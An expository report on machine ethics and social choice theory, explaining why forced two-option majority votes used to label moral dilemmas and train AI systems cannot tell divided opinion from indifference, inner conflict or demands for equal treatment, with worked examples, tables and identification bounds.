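# Why majority votes on moral questions cannot tell divided opinion from shared indifference

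## From moral judgements to a training label

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make automated systems act in morally acceptable ways. One method is to learn from people. Researchers describe a dilemma, ask a number of people what the system ought to do, reduce their answers to a training target, and fit a model that predicts the target for dilemmas nobody has answered. The question is often a forced choice, which accepts only "A" or "B" and not "either", "neither" or "do not decide on this basis".

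A nearly fifty-fifty split in the answers may mean that people disagree, that they do not care which option the system takes, or that they object to choosing between A and B on the grounds offered. The totals can look the same in all three cases, so a system that learns only from totals cannot treat them differently.

*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with two examples. One is a self-driving car that cannot avoid an accident but can choose between different accidents. The other is the kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and algorithms already determine who receives which kidney. In the proposal, people label each dilemma with the decision they judge morally correct. Researchers list the features that might matter (expected deaths and who was at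 fault for the car; urgency and the chance of rejection for the kidney exchange), and a program learns to predict the labels from these features.

### One question, from answer to label

Suppose a car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two people. Person A is 30 and person B is 70. They are otherwise alike, with the same risk of dying, and neither is crossing illegally. A researcher asks 100 people whether the car should spare A or B.

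Each of the 100 people has some view before the researcher collects anything. The profile is the full list of those views, one entry per person. Social choice theorists usually define it more narrowly. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) defines a profile as a list of rankings, one for each voter, and an anonymous profile as the fraction of voters who hold each possible ranking. Five options can be ranked in 120 ways, so an anonymous profile over them is a list of 120 fractions. Two options can be ranked in only two ways, A above B or B above A, and the two fractions add up to one, so a single number specifies the anonymous profile.

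That number is the vote share, p, which is the fraction of respondents who chose A. If everybody's view were a strict ranking, the vote share would lose only the respondents' names. But some views are not strict rankings, and definitions of a profile differ in which of these they allow. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, let each entry be a partial order, which can leave A and B unranked (though their definition, read literally, does not allow two different options to be tied). In this report, the profile covers whatever a person thinks about the case, including how much they mind and whether they accept age as a reason at all.

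The ballot first reduces each entry in the profile to one letter. A respondent who strongly favours the 30-year-old writes "A", and so does one who has no real preference and picks "A" arbitrarily. If 62 of 100 people write "A", the researcher can keep the share, p = 0.62, which drops the record of who answered what, or keep only the winning answer, called the majority label. The label would be the same if 99 people had written "A". The 100 people can fill in their ballots in 2^100 different ways, while the count has 101 possible values and the label, ignoring ties, has two.

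Majority voting is the most common way to reduce annotators' judgements to a single label, according to *Perspectives in Play* (2025), a paper on language-processing systems that learn from annotators who disagree. With two possible answers, the computer stores the result as a 0 or a 1. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) classes this as a hard label and contrasts it with a soft label, which keeps the distribution of answers, here p. Refinements such as weighting each annotator's vote by their estimated reliability still produce one answer per case.

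The choice between hard and soft labels matters once training starts. A typical classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, outputs a probability q that the answer is "A". Training adjusts q to reduce the loss

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

With a soft label of 0.62, the loss is smallest at q = 0.62. With a hard label, the researcher in effect replaces p with 1, so the second term vanishes and the loss keeps falling as q approaches 1. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) objects that this standard pipeline discards the spread of opinion that annotators supplied and a neural network can represent, which pushes the model towards false confidence on ambiguous cases. Keeping p answers that objection but doesn't fix the ballot, because a p of 0.5 doesn't show why each person chose the letter they did.

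Researchers can also keep annotators' answers separate during training. *Perspectives in Play* describes a setup that trains a separate classifier on each annotator's answers and combines the outputs only at the end. This preserves who gave which answer, and researchers may learn more from a person's answers over many cases than from a single one. But each answer still records only which option the annotator chose, not how strongly they felt about it.

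Language models are trained in much the same way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method for tuning chatbots to people's judgements, workers pick one of two responses to a prompt, and a second model learns to score responses in a way that fits their picks. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the method assumes a single true scoring function behind all the picks and treats disagreement as noise. They argue that when workers come from diverse backgrounds, the training combines their preferences in an opaque or flawed way. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent deployments deliberately reduce the picks to a majority label and treat the rest of the distribution as noise.

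This is often sensible. If annotators are judging a fact, such as whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each is independently right 80% of the time, the majority of five annotators is right about 94% of the time. Most of the minority votes are mistakes, and discarding them improves the data. But this argument requires a fact that people can be mistaken about, and it is hard to say what the 38 dissenters got wrong about whether to spare the 30-year-old.

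### Why machine ethics turned to voting theory

Moral philosophy does not readily supply the missing fact. *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) considers how the main Western traditions could be programmed and finds problems with each. Rules about what is permitted are easy to implement but rigid, and they sometimes fail to cover situations nobody foresaw. Weighing consequences takes complex calculations that can go wrong. Good character, the focus of the tradition that goes back to Aristotle, is opaque, and nobody knows what criterion to train it against. A programmer who could implement all of these would still have to choose one, and philosophers have not agreed on which.

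Some researchers concluded that they should ask the public and combine the answers. Noothigattu and colleagues argued most directly that the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions is the lack of a formal specification of the true ethical principles, and that aggregating people's opinions lets a designer go ahead without one. They built such a system from the answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey of car dilemmas. Conitzer and colleagues were more tentative in their 2017 paper. They noted that people disagree about which factors are morally relevant, and even more about which matters most. For example, some think it wrong to lie to protect a family member, while others think it a duty. They suggested that a moral AI system might not have to settle these disagreements, because it may be enough to learn how much various people value each factor and then hold a vote among models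 of their values. They also hoped that combining many people's views would cancel out individual moral mistakes, which partly returns to the cat-and-dog reasoning.

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, already covered such votes. Its modern form dates from the 1950s, when Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of merging rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless a single voter decides the outcome. Much of the later work compares the imperfect methods that remain. In an example from a 2024 paper by Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options. A points system puts C first, a runoff puts A first, and a method based on head-to-head contests puts B first.

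That kind of conflict between voting rules mostly disappears when there are only two options, as in the car question, and simple majority is a natural rule. But textbook social choice theory starts from the preferences people have, while the researcher with the survey has only the letters they wrote down. Baum and Slavkovik think that social aggregation merely moves the moral choices somewhere less visible, and they include among those choices how a designer elicits and measures individual preferences. Even someone who likes the general approach would find it hard to disagree with them that elicitation and measurement involve moral choices.

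### Three populations with the same vote

Imagine that the researcher puts the car question to three different populations of 100 people.

| Population | What its members think | Votes for A when forced | What they would accept from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 insist on sparing A, 50 insist on sparing B | 50 | Each half rejects the other half's answer |
| Second | All 100 do not mind who is spared | About 50 | Either answer, for any reason |
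| Third | All 100 insist that the difference in age be ignored | About 50 | Any choice that takes no account of age |

The first population has a split opinion. The second is indifferent. Its members judge the two outcomes equally good, and a small improvement to either one would make them prefer it. Members of the third have an equal-treatment preference, which the ballot did not measure. They feel strongly that the decision must ignore the feature in which A and B differ.

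The "about 50" assumes that people without a strict preference toss a fair coin when the survey forces them to answer, though real respondents may do something else. Under this assumption, the second and third populations produce 50 votes for A on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so most surveys give A between 40 and 60 votes. Only about 8% of surveys end in an exact tie, and the other 92% yield a majority label determined by chance. In roughly six surveys out of ten, one side leads by 53 to 47 or more.

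This scatter identifies the coin tosses only because the researcher in the example can question everybody, so the first population always returns exactly 50. If the 100 respondents are instead a random draw from a large public that is firmly split down the middle, the count varies from survey to survey just as it does for 100 coin tosses. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per person cannot separate a population that is indifferent throughout from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) claims more broadly that anonymous two-way answers leave different meanings of disagreement indistinguishable, and that better statistical analysis of those answers cannot help.

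This matters because the three populations want different things from the car. The first has a dispute, so whoever programs the car will overrule someone, and has to decide whether to side with one half, alternate between them, look for a compromise or refer the question to a body with the authority to settle it. As Conitzer and colleagues observed in 2024, people who cannot agree on a restaurant can split up and eat in two places. One could likewise build separate AI systems for separate groups, but pedestrians share the road with other people's cars, so separate systems would not resolve their dispute.

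The second population, which is indifferent, leaves the programmer free to choose either option. In Baum and Slavkovik's account, a machine making a moral decision first works out which factors are morally relevant, then which options are permissible, and finally picks among the permissible ones, where ordinary considerations such as efficiency may come in. Indifferent people have in effect declared both options permissible, so they have no complaint if the programmer chooses the side that is mechanically simpler to swerve towards or needs less code.

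The third population's demand belongs at the start of that sequence, because its members deny that age is morally relevant. Conitzer and colleagues (2017) ask a similar question about kidneys, namely whether it is relevant that one possible recipient has made a large donation to medical research. A survey that offers the donor and the non-donor as options A and B assumes that respondents will choose between them, and someone who thinks the donation is irrelevant has no way to say so. In the vocabulary of Greene and colleagues, the demand is closer to a constraint, which rules things out, than to a preference, which ranks them. It also applies to the decision rule, the policy that fixes what the car does in every case. One crash cannot show whether the rule meets the demand, because a car that spares a 30-year-old may have ignored age completely.

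Suppose a system follows the rule that whenever two people differ only in age, it spares the younger. In the first population, 50 people get their way in every such crash and 50 never do. The second population would accept the rule. In the third, all 100 people object to it. Yet a survey of the third population could easily have produced this rule. If their coin flips split 53 to 47 in favor of "A", the majority label would be "A", and a system that treats the label as the right answer would adopt the rule.

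## What people can mean by "either is acceptable"

Adding a third box marked "either is acceptable" would only partly fix the car survey. The first population would still write "A" or "B", so the researcher could tell them from the other two. But people who don't mind which pedestrian the car spares would tick the new box, and so would people who insist that the car ignore age. So might respondents who find the choice agonising, who think both acts permissible but privately favour one, who do not want a death on their conscience, or who have never thought about the matter.

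### Indifference and conflict

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) illustrates indifference with a runaway trolley that can spare either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Nothing most people care about favours either object. In the paper's example of conflict, the trolley can spare either your mother or 1,000 other people. There are strong reasons for each option, and neither set outweighs the other.

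A small change to one option distinguishes people who are indifferent from people who are torn. If we tape a coin to the plastic bag, anyone who was indifferent now has a reason to spare the bag. If we add one more person to the 1,000, somebody who was torn is probably still torn, even though another life is at stake. If the two sides had been exactly balanced, the extra life would have settled the choice.

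The philosopher Ruth Chang calls the reasoning behind this test the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces it to the 1950s, when R. Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later gave a much-discussed example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. The argument below applies to that example, using a pay rise as the improvement and making every comparison in the same respect, such as how good a life each career offers.

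1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
2. The legal career with a small pay rise is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the pay rise is still not better than the musical career.
4. Therefore the original careers are not equally good either, and none of the three standard relations (better, worse, equally good) holds between them.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. By premise 2, the legal career with the pay rise is better than the legal career without it. If the two original careers were equally good, the legal career with the pay rise would also be better than the musical one, which contradicts premise 3.

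Many philosophers who accept the conclusion say the careers are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them. This is a claim about the careers, whereas conflict is a state of the person choosing. Someone can be conflicted about two options when one is better but they haven't worked out which.

The main objection is that the apparent incomparability is really vagueness. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does. On this view, one of the three standard relations (better, worse or equally good) may hold between the careers, but it is indeterminate which. A person's inability to call either career better then shows only that neither is clearly better, which is not enough to justify premises 1 and 3.

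John Broome gave the objection its best-known form. He fixes the musical career as a standard and imagines a line of legal careers, running from much worse than it to much better. In the middle is a zone where neither career seems better. Broome argues that this zone must be vague, using what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Suppose that in the middle of the zone it is plainly false that either career is better. Near the upper edge there should be legal careers for which "the musical career is better" is false and "the legal career is better" is borderline. The principle would make those borderline claims true, so the zone would need an implausibly sharp edge. Other philosophers have since published many counterexamples to the principle, which make Broome's argument less convincing, according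 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Defenders of the vagueness view now also appeal to simplicity. They argue that everybody already accepts that evaluative words are vague, so if vagueness can explain the hard cases, we don't need to add a more mysterious kind of relation.

Chang concedes that the small-improvement argument is, on its own, consistent with vagueness. Her reply relies on what she calls resolutional remainder, the question still open after someone settles a case by stipulation. Once we stipulate that a borderline bald man counts as bald, there is nothing more to find out. But if a friend stipulates that the legal career counts as better, the person choosing still wants to know how the careers compare. I think most people would react the same way to a stipulation about their mother and the 1,000.

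A defender of vagueness could answer that this feeling comes from the low stakes, since very little depends on who counts as bald. The dispute matters less to a survey researcher than it might seem, because on both accounts the respondent has not judged the options equal.

Chang herself does not think the careers are incomparable. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she argues for a fourth relation, "on a par", which holds when two things are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither is less creative than the other, but their fields are so different that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. To show that they are comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. That last sculptor is comparable with Mozart,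 and a small step along one dimension shouldn't destroy comparability, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument works like the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. If "is comparable with" is vague, many harmless steps can add up to a false conclusion.

Parity and incomparability seem impossible to tell apart from people's choices, because in both cases a small improvement to one option doesn't make people prefer it to the other. The available test is to ask people how they regard the options. Someone who thinks they are on a par will say that they can be compared, but that neither is better and they are not equal, while someone who thinks they are incomparable will say that the comparison fails. Few survey respondents are likely to have a view on this.

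### Reading indecision from choices

Economists usually prefer to infer preferences from what people choose, and many have assumed that preferences inferred this way must be complete, with every pair of options either ranked or tied. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) dispute this. They distinguish indifference from indecisiveness by comparing both options with third options, a criterion that Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) restate in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*. A person is indifferent between x and y if they strictly prefer neither, every third option that beats one also beats the other, and every third option that loses to one also loses to the other. A person is indecisive if they strictly prefer neither, but some third option beats one and not the other. For example, x with a few dollars added might beat x but not y.

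Raz's careers show the two patterns. Suppose we can observe every option that a person would be willing to take from each menu.

| Menu | Indifferent person would take | Indecisive person would take |
|---|---|---|
| Law, music | Either | Either |
| Law, law with a pay rise | Law with the rise | Law with the rise |
| Law with a pay rise, music | Law with the rise | Either |
| All three | Law with the rise | Law with the rise, or music |

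The right-hand column violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard consistency condition. Under that axiom, if a person would take law when music is on offer, they must also be willing to take law from any menu that contains it and from which they would take music. The indecisive person would take music from both the first and last menus, but law only from the first. Eliaz and Ok weaken the axiom so that law must be acceptable only if, for each option the person would take from the current menu, there is some menu containing that option from which they would take law. The indecisive person would never take law when law with a pay rise is on offer, so their choices are consistent under the weaker axiom.

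With only two options, there is no third option z, so the criterion counts anyone without a strict preference as indifferent, including the person torn between their mother and the 1,000. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) adds that requiring preferences to obey the criterion places no further restriction on the choices themselves. The criterion is therefore a principled way to label preferences, and choice data alone could not prove the labels wrong.

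It also labels some people who feel no conflict as indecisive. Suppose a person values everything on a single scale but notices only differences greater than 1 point. Music is worth 10.5 points to them, law 9.8, and law with a pay rise 11. They notice the rise when they compare the two legal jobs, which are 1.2 points apart, but they notice no difference in value between music and either legal job, because those gaps are only 0.7 and 0.5 points. Their choices match the right-hand column exactly. A bigger improvement can help distinguish this person from someone who is torn. This person would prefer any legal job worth more than 11.5 points to music, while somebody torn over their mother might stay torn even if the trolley threatened another 500 people.

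Researchers often see only one choice at a time, which adds noise. Ok and Tserenjigmid consider a person who picks x over y half the time and x over z half the time, but always picks y over z. No complete ranking fits this pattern, so indifference cannot fully explain it. But someone who picks x over y 99 times in 100 passes their test for indifference, even though a firm preference with an occasional mistake is a more likely explanation. They therefore treat passing the test as necessary for indifference but not sufficient.

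Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, avoided some of this noise by letting subjects select as many options as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift cards. One menu later determined what subjects received. Those who had selected everything on it received an item at random, so anyone with a favourite risked missing it by selecting everything. On menus with two options, subjects selected both about 16% of the time. Of the 138 subjects, 100 behaved roughly as if they were maximising a consistent ranking, and 83% of those rankings contained at least one tie.

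Gerasimou also shows what can go wrong without such an option. Anna prefers planting trees to building a playground, while Basel and Cora do not mind either way. If all three must name one project, Basel and Cora may both happen to write "playground", and the majority then chooses a project that nobody prefers. If Basel and Cora each toss a fair coin to decide, this happens one time in four.

*Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), a fuller account of the experiment, covers 282 subjects, some of whom could also postpone a choice at a small cost. Models with incomplete preferences best fit 21% of subjects, and the data distinguished indifference from indecisiveness for nearly two thirds of that group. But a subject who cannot compare the options may also select all of them and let chance decide, so selecting both is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks.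 Moral surveys have a further problem because researchers cannot give respondents one of the two outcomes as a reward.

### Permission, responsibility and having no view

Some people who tick "either" mean that neither act would be wrong, and are not comparing how good the options are. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, discusses a case from John Taurek in which someone can save either the life of one stranger, X, or the arm of another, Y. Taurek thinks that if the choice were Y's, Y would be morally free to save his own arm. Y presumably has a strong preference for saving his arm, but he can still agree that saving X would also be permissible. To detect this kind of view, a survey has to ask whether choosing A would be wrong, whether choosing B would be wrong, and only then which the respondent would choose. It should also specify who is acting. Taurek assumes that what Y ought to do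 must be the same as what an outsider ought to do, but Parfit asks whether an outsider might have a duty to save X that Y does not have. A respondent could likewise allow a driver to protect their own child but deny a car manufacturer the same freedom.

Other respondents have a preference but don't want to be the one who acts on it. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) cites psychological research in which people facing moral choices did not want to "play god" and preferred that somebody or something else take responsibility. A researcher can test for this by keeping the options fixed and changing who decides. A respondent who declines to choose between two patients but hopes the hospital will pick the younger one doesn't want to be the one who decides.

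People may also choose "either is acceptable" because they have no opinion. They may not know enough about the options, or may never have considered what they value. Information and time should help them, whereas somebody who is conflicted may already know everything relevant. To tell the two apart, a researcher can explain the case, wait a week and ask again. Answers that change with the order or wording of the questions also suggest that the respondent had no settled view. It makes sense to inform people who lack a view before acting, but it is pointless to delay for people who are indifferent.

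One person can be in several of these states at once. In Sophie's choice, a concentration camp guard orders a mother to choose which of her two children he will kill, and says he will kill both if she refuses. McElfresh and colleagues use it to illustrate a symmetrical dilemma, since every reason Sophie has for protecting one child applies equally to the other. Although this symmetry suggests indifference, she is not indifferent by the small-improvement test, because an offer of extra bread for one child would hardly settle her choice.

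That result could mean that Sophie is in conflict, or that she refuses to let bread count as a reason for a child's death. If she refuses, the bread doesn't test how the children's claims compare. A fairer test would improve something she does accept as a reason, such as one child's chance of surviving the camp. She may also refuse responsibility for the choice, and be relieved if the guard tossed a coin, even though the coin would not make either outcome any less terrible.

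### Two strong preferences for indifference

People sometimes say they have a strong preference for indifference, which can mean two different things. They may firmly believe that both options are acceptable, or they may demand that whoever decides not discriminate between the people affected. The second is an equal-treatment preference, which Flanigan and Si treat as a preference about the whole decision rule.

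Suppose Maria is certain that sparing the 30-year-old and sparing the 70-year-old are equally good. It would take a very good argument to change her mind, and she may object to anyone who claims the car must spare the younger person. But she would give up nothing to change which of the two survives.

David insists that the car ignore age. He too might give up nothing to change who survives a particular crash, as long as age played no part in the decision. But he would give up a good deal to change a rule that always spares the younger person. He might pay more for a car without that rule, or campaign for a law against it.

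Maria and David would both score zero on the survey question "How strongly do you prefer A to B?" Asking how confident they are would not tell them apart either, because both may be completely confident. Asking how much they would mind if the car always spared the younger person would, because Maria would not mind at all and David would mind very much.

The small-improvement test does not separate Maria's view from David's. If hitting one pedestrian would only break a leg, both can agree that the car should hit that one, because David objects to using age as a reason but not to counting injuries. The researcher can reveal David's objection by changing age alone. If the 70-year-old becomes 95, Maria may start to favour the younger person, while David will still say that age must not matter. If the two pedestrians swap ages and everything else stays the same, David will object to any rule that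 changes what the car does.

### Impartiality does not choose an action

David has said what must not influence the car, but not where it should go. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) describe this gap in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, using the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of impartiality. For Gert, impartiality is purely negative, meaning that a choice is impartial if a certain sort of consideration has no influence on it. In the car dilemmas, the excluded considerations are the victims' personal characteristics. Excluding them doesn't settle what the car should do, so somebody has to add a rule that does.

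Paulo and colleagues discuss several such rules. The car could stay on course (inaction), draw lots, alternate between staying on course and swerving, or save as many lives as possible. All of these rules ignore age and gender, but who dies can depend on which one the car follows. The table applies them to three crashes: a woman ahead and a man in the only path to the side; three people ahead and one to the side; and a mother and child ahead, where swerving left kills only the child and swerving right kills only the mother.

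| Rule | Woman or man | Three people or one | Mother and child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | The woman dies | The three die | Both die |
| Lottery among all manoeuvres | Each has a 50% risk | The three have a 50% risk | One chance in three each that the child, the mother or both die |
| Alternation | The woman in one crash, the man in the next | The three in one crash, the one in the next | Both die in every third crash, if the car takes the manoeuvres in turn |
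| Save the most lives | No answer | The one dies | The car swerves, but the rule does not say which way |

In the crash with the mother and child, two people die if the car does nothing, and an average of one and a third die if it uses the lottery. If the car first discards any manoeuvre that kills more people than necessary and then draws lots among the rest, exactly one person dies, and the mother and child have the same chance of surviving.

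These differences are easy to miss when people talk about "equality". Some people who ask for equal treatment want each potential victim to have the same chance of survival. Inaction does not provide this, because the woman dies simply for being in front of the car. Inaction is still impartial in Gert's sense, since her gender plays no part. If older pedestrians take longer to clear the road, inaction could also kill more old people than young ones over many crashes, even though the software does not use age.

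Conversely, a respondent who picks a lottery may have no liking for lotteries but see it as the only impartial answer on the form. Paulo and colleagues interpret earlier findings that people like random choice in this way. In their own survey, inaction received more support than a lottery or alternation did.

A looser notion of impartiality excludes only morally irrelevant differences. Preferring to save a doctor over a criminal might then count as impartial, on the grounds that doctors do more good. But people would have to agree on which differences are relevant, and disagreement about that was one reason for holding a survey.

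Even people who all demand impartiality in the strict sense can disagree about which rule should then decide what the car does. Half may insist on a lottery because it gives everyone the same chance, and half on inaction because they do not want the car to select a victim. If the researcher then asks them to vote between these two rules, a fifty-fifty result will be as hard to interpret as the original vote between A and B.

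## Why the same vote total fits many distributions of opinion

People who answer a question with two options, A and B, fall into three groups, whether the options are two pedestrians or two rules for choosing between them. Let a be the fraction who strictly prefer A, b the fraction who strictly prefer B, and e the fraction with no strict preference, so that a + b + e = 1. People in the third group may be indifferent or conflicted, prefer equal treatment, or have no view.

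Suppose everyone with a strict preference votes for it. The rest still have to write something, and θ, the tie-breaking share, is the fraction of them who write "A". The vote share is then

p = a + θe.

The fraction voting for B is b + (1 − θ)e, which equals 1 − p, so counting the B votes adds no information. The researcher has one observed number, p, and three unknowns, a, e and θ, because b is whatever remains. Knowing θ would still leave two unknowns.

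Many populations fit the same p if people without a strict preference vote by tossing a fair coin. In one such population, everybody has a strict preference. Replacing one supporter of A and one supporter of B with two indifferent people doesn't change the expected vote share, because the two coin tosses produce one vote for A and one for B on average, the same as the original pair. We can repeat this swap until A or B has no supporters left, and every population along the way has a different a, b and e but the same p.

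*What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves a more general version that also allows people to answer differently on different occasions. With fair coins, anonymous two-way answers determine only the net preference, a − b, which equals 2p − 1. The paper derives exactly which combinations of e and lasting disagreement between people fit a given net preference. Unless the vote is unanimous, a whole region of combinations fits.

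### Why a larger survey does not help

With 100 randomly chosen respondents and a true p of 0.7, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. With 10,000 respondents it is about 0.9 points, and with a million about 0.09. A researcher with a million answers knows p very precisely but still cannot tell how much of it came from a and how much from θe.

Econometricians treat these as separate problems. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, distinguishes statistical inference, which deals with the limits of a finite sample, from identification, which deals with what a researcher could conclude from an unlimited one. He compares one identification problem to watching a person and their reflection move almost simultaneously. Someone who knew nothing about optics could watch any number of people in front of mirrors without learning whether the image causes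 the person to move.

*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines identification formally. A quantity is identified if, given the model, unlimited data of the available type would determine it uniquely. If it is not identified, there is no consistent estimator, meaning no procedure that closes in on the true value as the data grow. In the car survey, p is identified but e is not.

A better statistical test would not help either. Suppose the votes from two populations follow the same distribution, and a test uses the votes to identify the population. The test will then pick the first population with the same probability, r, whichever one is real. Its error rate is therefore 1 − r when the first is real and r when the second is, and at least one of those numbers is a half or more. As *What Does Disagreement Mean?* points out, this matters whenever the two populations call for different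 actions. No procedure that uses only the votes can then choose reliably between the actions.

All of this depends on the type of data, because Lewbel's definition refers to the data the researcher has. A ballot with a third answer supplies a different type, from which it may be possible to recover e.

### Two totals, five populations

The table gives the three populations from the car survey, followed by two that produce a 70:30 vote.

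| Population | a | b | e | Expected p, with fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split opinion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Everyone indifferent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Everyone wants age ignored | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 70 for A, 30 for B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 40 for A, 60 do not mind | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The second and third rows are identical, so even all three fractions together would not separate indifference from a demand that age be ignored.

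Noise can also produce an even vote. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* constructs one population of identical people who always have a preference, but who would each favour A on half of all occasions and B on the other half. In *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026) likewise start from the observation that comparisons between two options cannot distinguish structural disagreement from noise. A designer might reasonably average people's answers if they are wavering, but that would be an odd response to a population in two firm camps.

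The majority label is "A" for both of the 70:30 populations. A car that spares A goes against the wishes of 30 people if 70 prefer A and 30 prefer B, but against no one's wishes if 40 prefer A and the other 60 do not mind.

If the only aim is to satisfy more strict preferences than one frustrates, A is the better choice in both populations, because the net preference for A is 40 points in each. With fair coins and enough respondents, the majority label also correctly identifies the larger of the two camps. This defence of forced votes works only for that aim, and it depends heavily on the coins being fair.

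### How much indifference a vote can hide

With fair coins, θ is one half, so a = p − e/2 and b = 1 − p − e/2. Neither fraction can be negative, which means that e can be at most 2p and at most 2(1 − p). Together these give

e ≤ 2 × min(p, 1 − p).

The fraction of people without a strict preference is at most twice the losing side's share of the vote. If all 30 votes for B came from coin tosses, about 30 more tosses must have landed on A, so about 60 people tossed coins. This is the population of 40 and 60 in the table, the most extreme one that fits a 70:30 vote. The limit is 100% for an even vote, 80% at 60:40, 40% at 80:20 and 20% at 90:10. A real survey gives only an estimate of p, and any error in that estimate doubles in the limit. With 100 respondents and a 70:30 result, the 60% limit could be off by 18 points in either direction.

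If people with no preference choose as if flipping a fair coin, a 90:10 result means that at most a fifth of the population has no preference, so lopsided votes look fairly safe to interpret. That limit depends on the fair-coin assumption, which *What Does Disagreement Mean?* adopts deliberately to test forced choice under the most favorable conditions.

If θ is some other known number, the two conditions become e ≤ p/θ and e ≤ (1 − p)/(1 − θ). When θ equals p, both limits are 1, so the entire population may have no preference. Suppose nobody minds which pedestrian the car spares, but 90% of people click whichever option is on the left, and A is always on the left. A then wins 90% to 10%. If everyone clicks the left-hand option, the vote for A is unanimous, even though nobody prefers it.

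A researcher who does not know θ therefore cannot rule out any value of e from 0 to 1, whatever the vote. The vote still gives some information about preferences. Manski states that, in general, choosing an action reveals only that the person weakly prefers it to the alternatives, so a vote for A shows that the voter does not strictly prefer B. If a survey splits 70:30 in favor of A, at most 70% of respondents strictly prefer A and at most 30% strictly prefer B, but either share could be zero.

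Manski recommends starting with the data alone and then adding assumptions one at a time to see how much each contributes. For a vote share of exactly 0.7, this gives the following ranges.

| What the researcher assumes | Strictly prefer A | Strictly prefer B | No strict preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about θ | 0–70% | 0–30% | 0–100% |
| θ is between 0.4 and 0.6 | 25–70% | 0–30% | 0–75% |
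| θ is exactly 0.5 | 40–70% | 0–30% | 0–60% |
| Everyone has a strict preference | 70% | 30% | 0% |

The precise answer in the bottom row comes entirely from the assumption. Stronger assumptions allow more precise conclusions but make them less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He applies the same method to surveys in which some people skip a question about their income, and the width of the bounds depends on how many skip it. A forced choice is a harder case because the researcher does not know how many answers are missing.

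When θ is unknown, even the direction of the net preference is uncertain. McElfresh and colleagues give a hypothetical example with 16 stakeholders. When they have to choose, 10 pick X and 6 pick Y. When they may also say they are undecided, 4 pick X, 5 pick Y, and 7 are undecided. X wins the forced vote even though more people strictly prefer Y. If nobody's strict preferences changed between the two surveys, six of the seven undecided people must have picked X when forced, which makes θ about 0.86.

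How far θ is from a half in practice is an empirical question. Randomising which option appears on the left brings θ close to a half among people who choose by position, but it has no such effect on people who choose by content. A respondent who thinks the car should ignore age, but has to pick somebody, may well save the 30-year-old because saving more years of life is the most obvious reason available. If most people in that position do the same, θ is high even when the options are randomised. There are signs that the assumption that θ is a half fails for moral questions. The kidney-allocation data that McElfresh and colleagues collected suggest a θ well above a half in favour of the more popular patient, and in some surveys about self-driving cars, more people choose equal treatment when it is an option than the coin-toss bound allows.

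### What the majority label discards

A researcher who keeps p can at least calculate these bounds. The label "A" alone implies only that p was above a half, so with fair coins e could be anything from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that classifies the emotion in recorded voices, points out that the label can also hide a tie settled by an outside rule. A hidden tie distorts how researchers later score a model. If 50 people choose A, 50 choose B, and the rule breaks ties alphabetically, the label is A, and a model that answers B is marked wrong even though it agrees with just as many people.

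Small panels make the label even less informative. Three annotators always produce a majority on a two-way question, and if all three toss coins, they will be unanimous a quarter of the time. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) used three annotators for 100 everyday moral dilemmas and settled their disagreements by majority vote. Any two annotators agreed on which action was preferable between 65% and 69% of the time, which the paper attributes to the moral ambiguity of many of the dilemmas. That may be right, but we would also expect about 67% agreement if the annotators were indifferent about two thirds of the dilemmas, tossed coins for those, and were unanimous about the rest.

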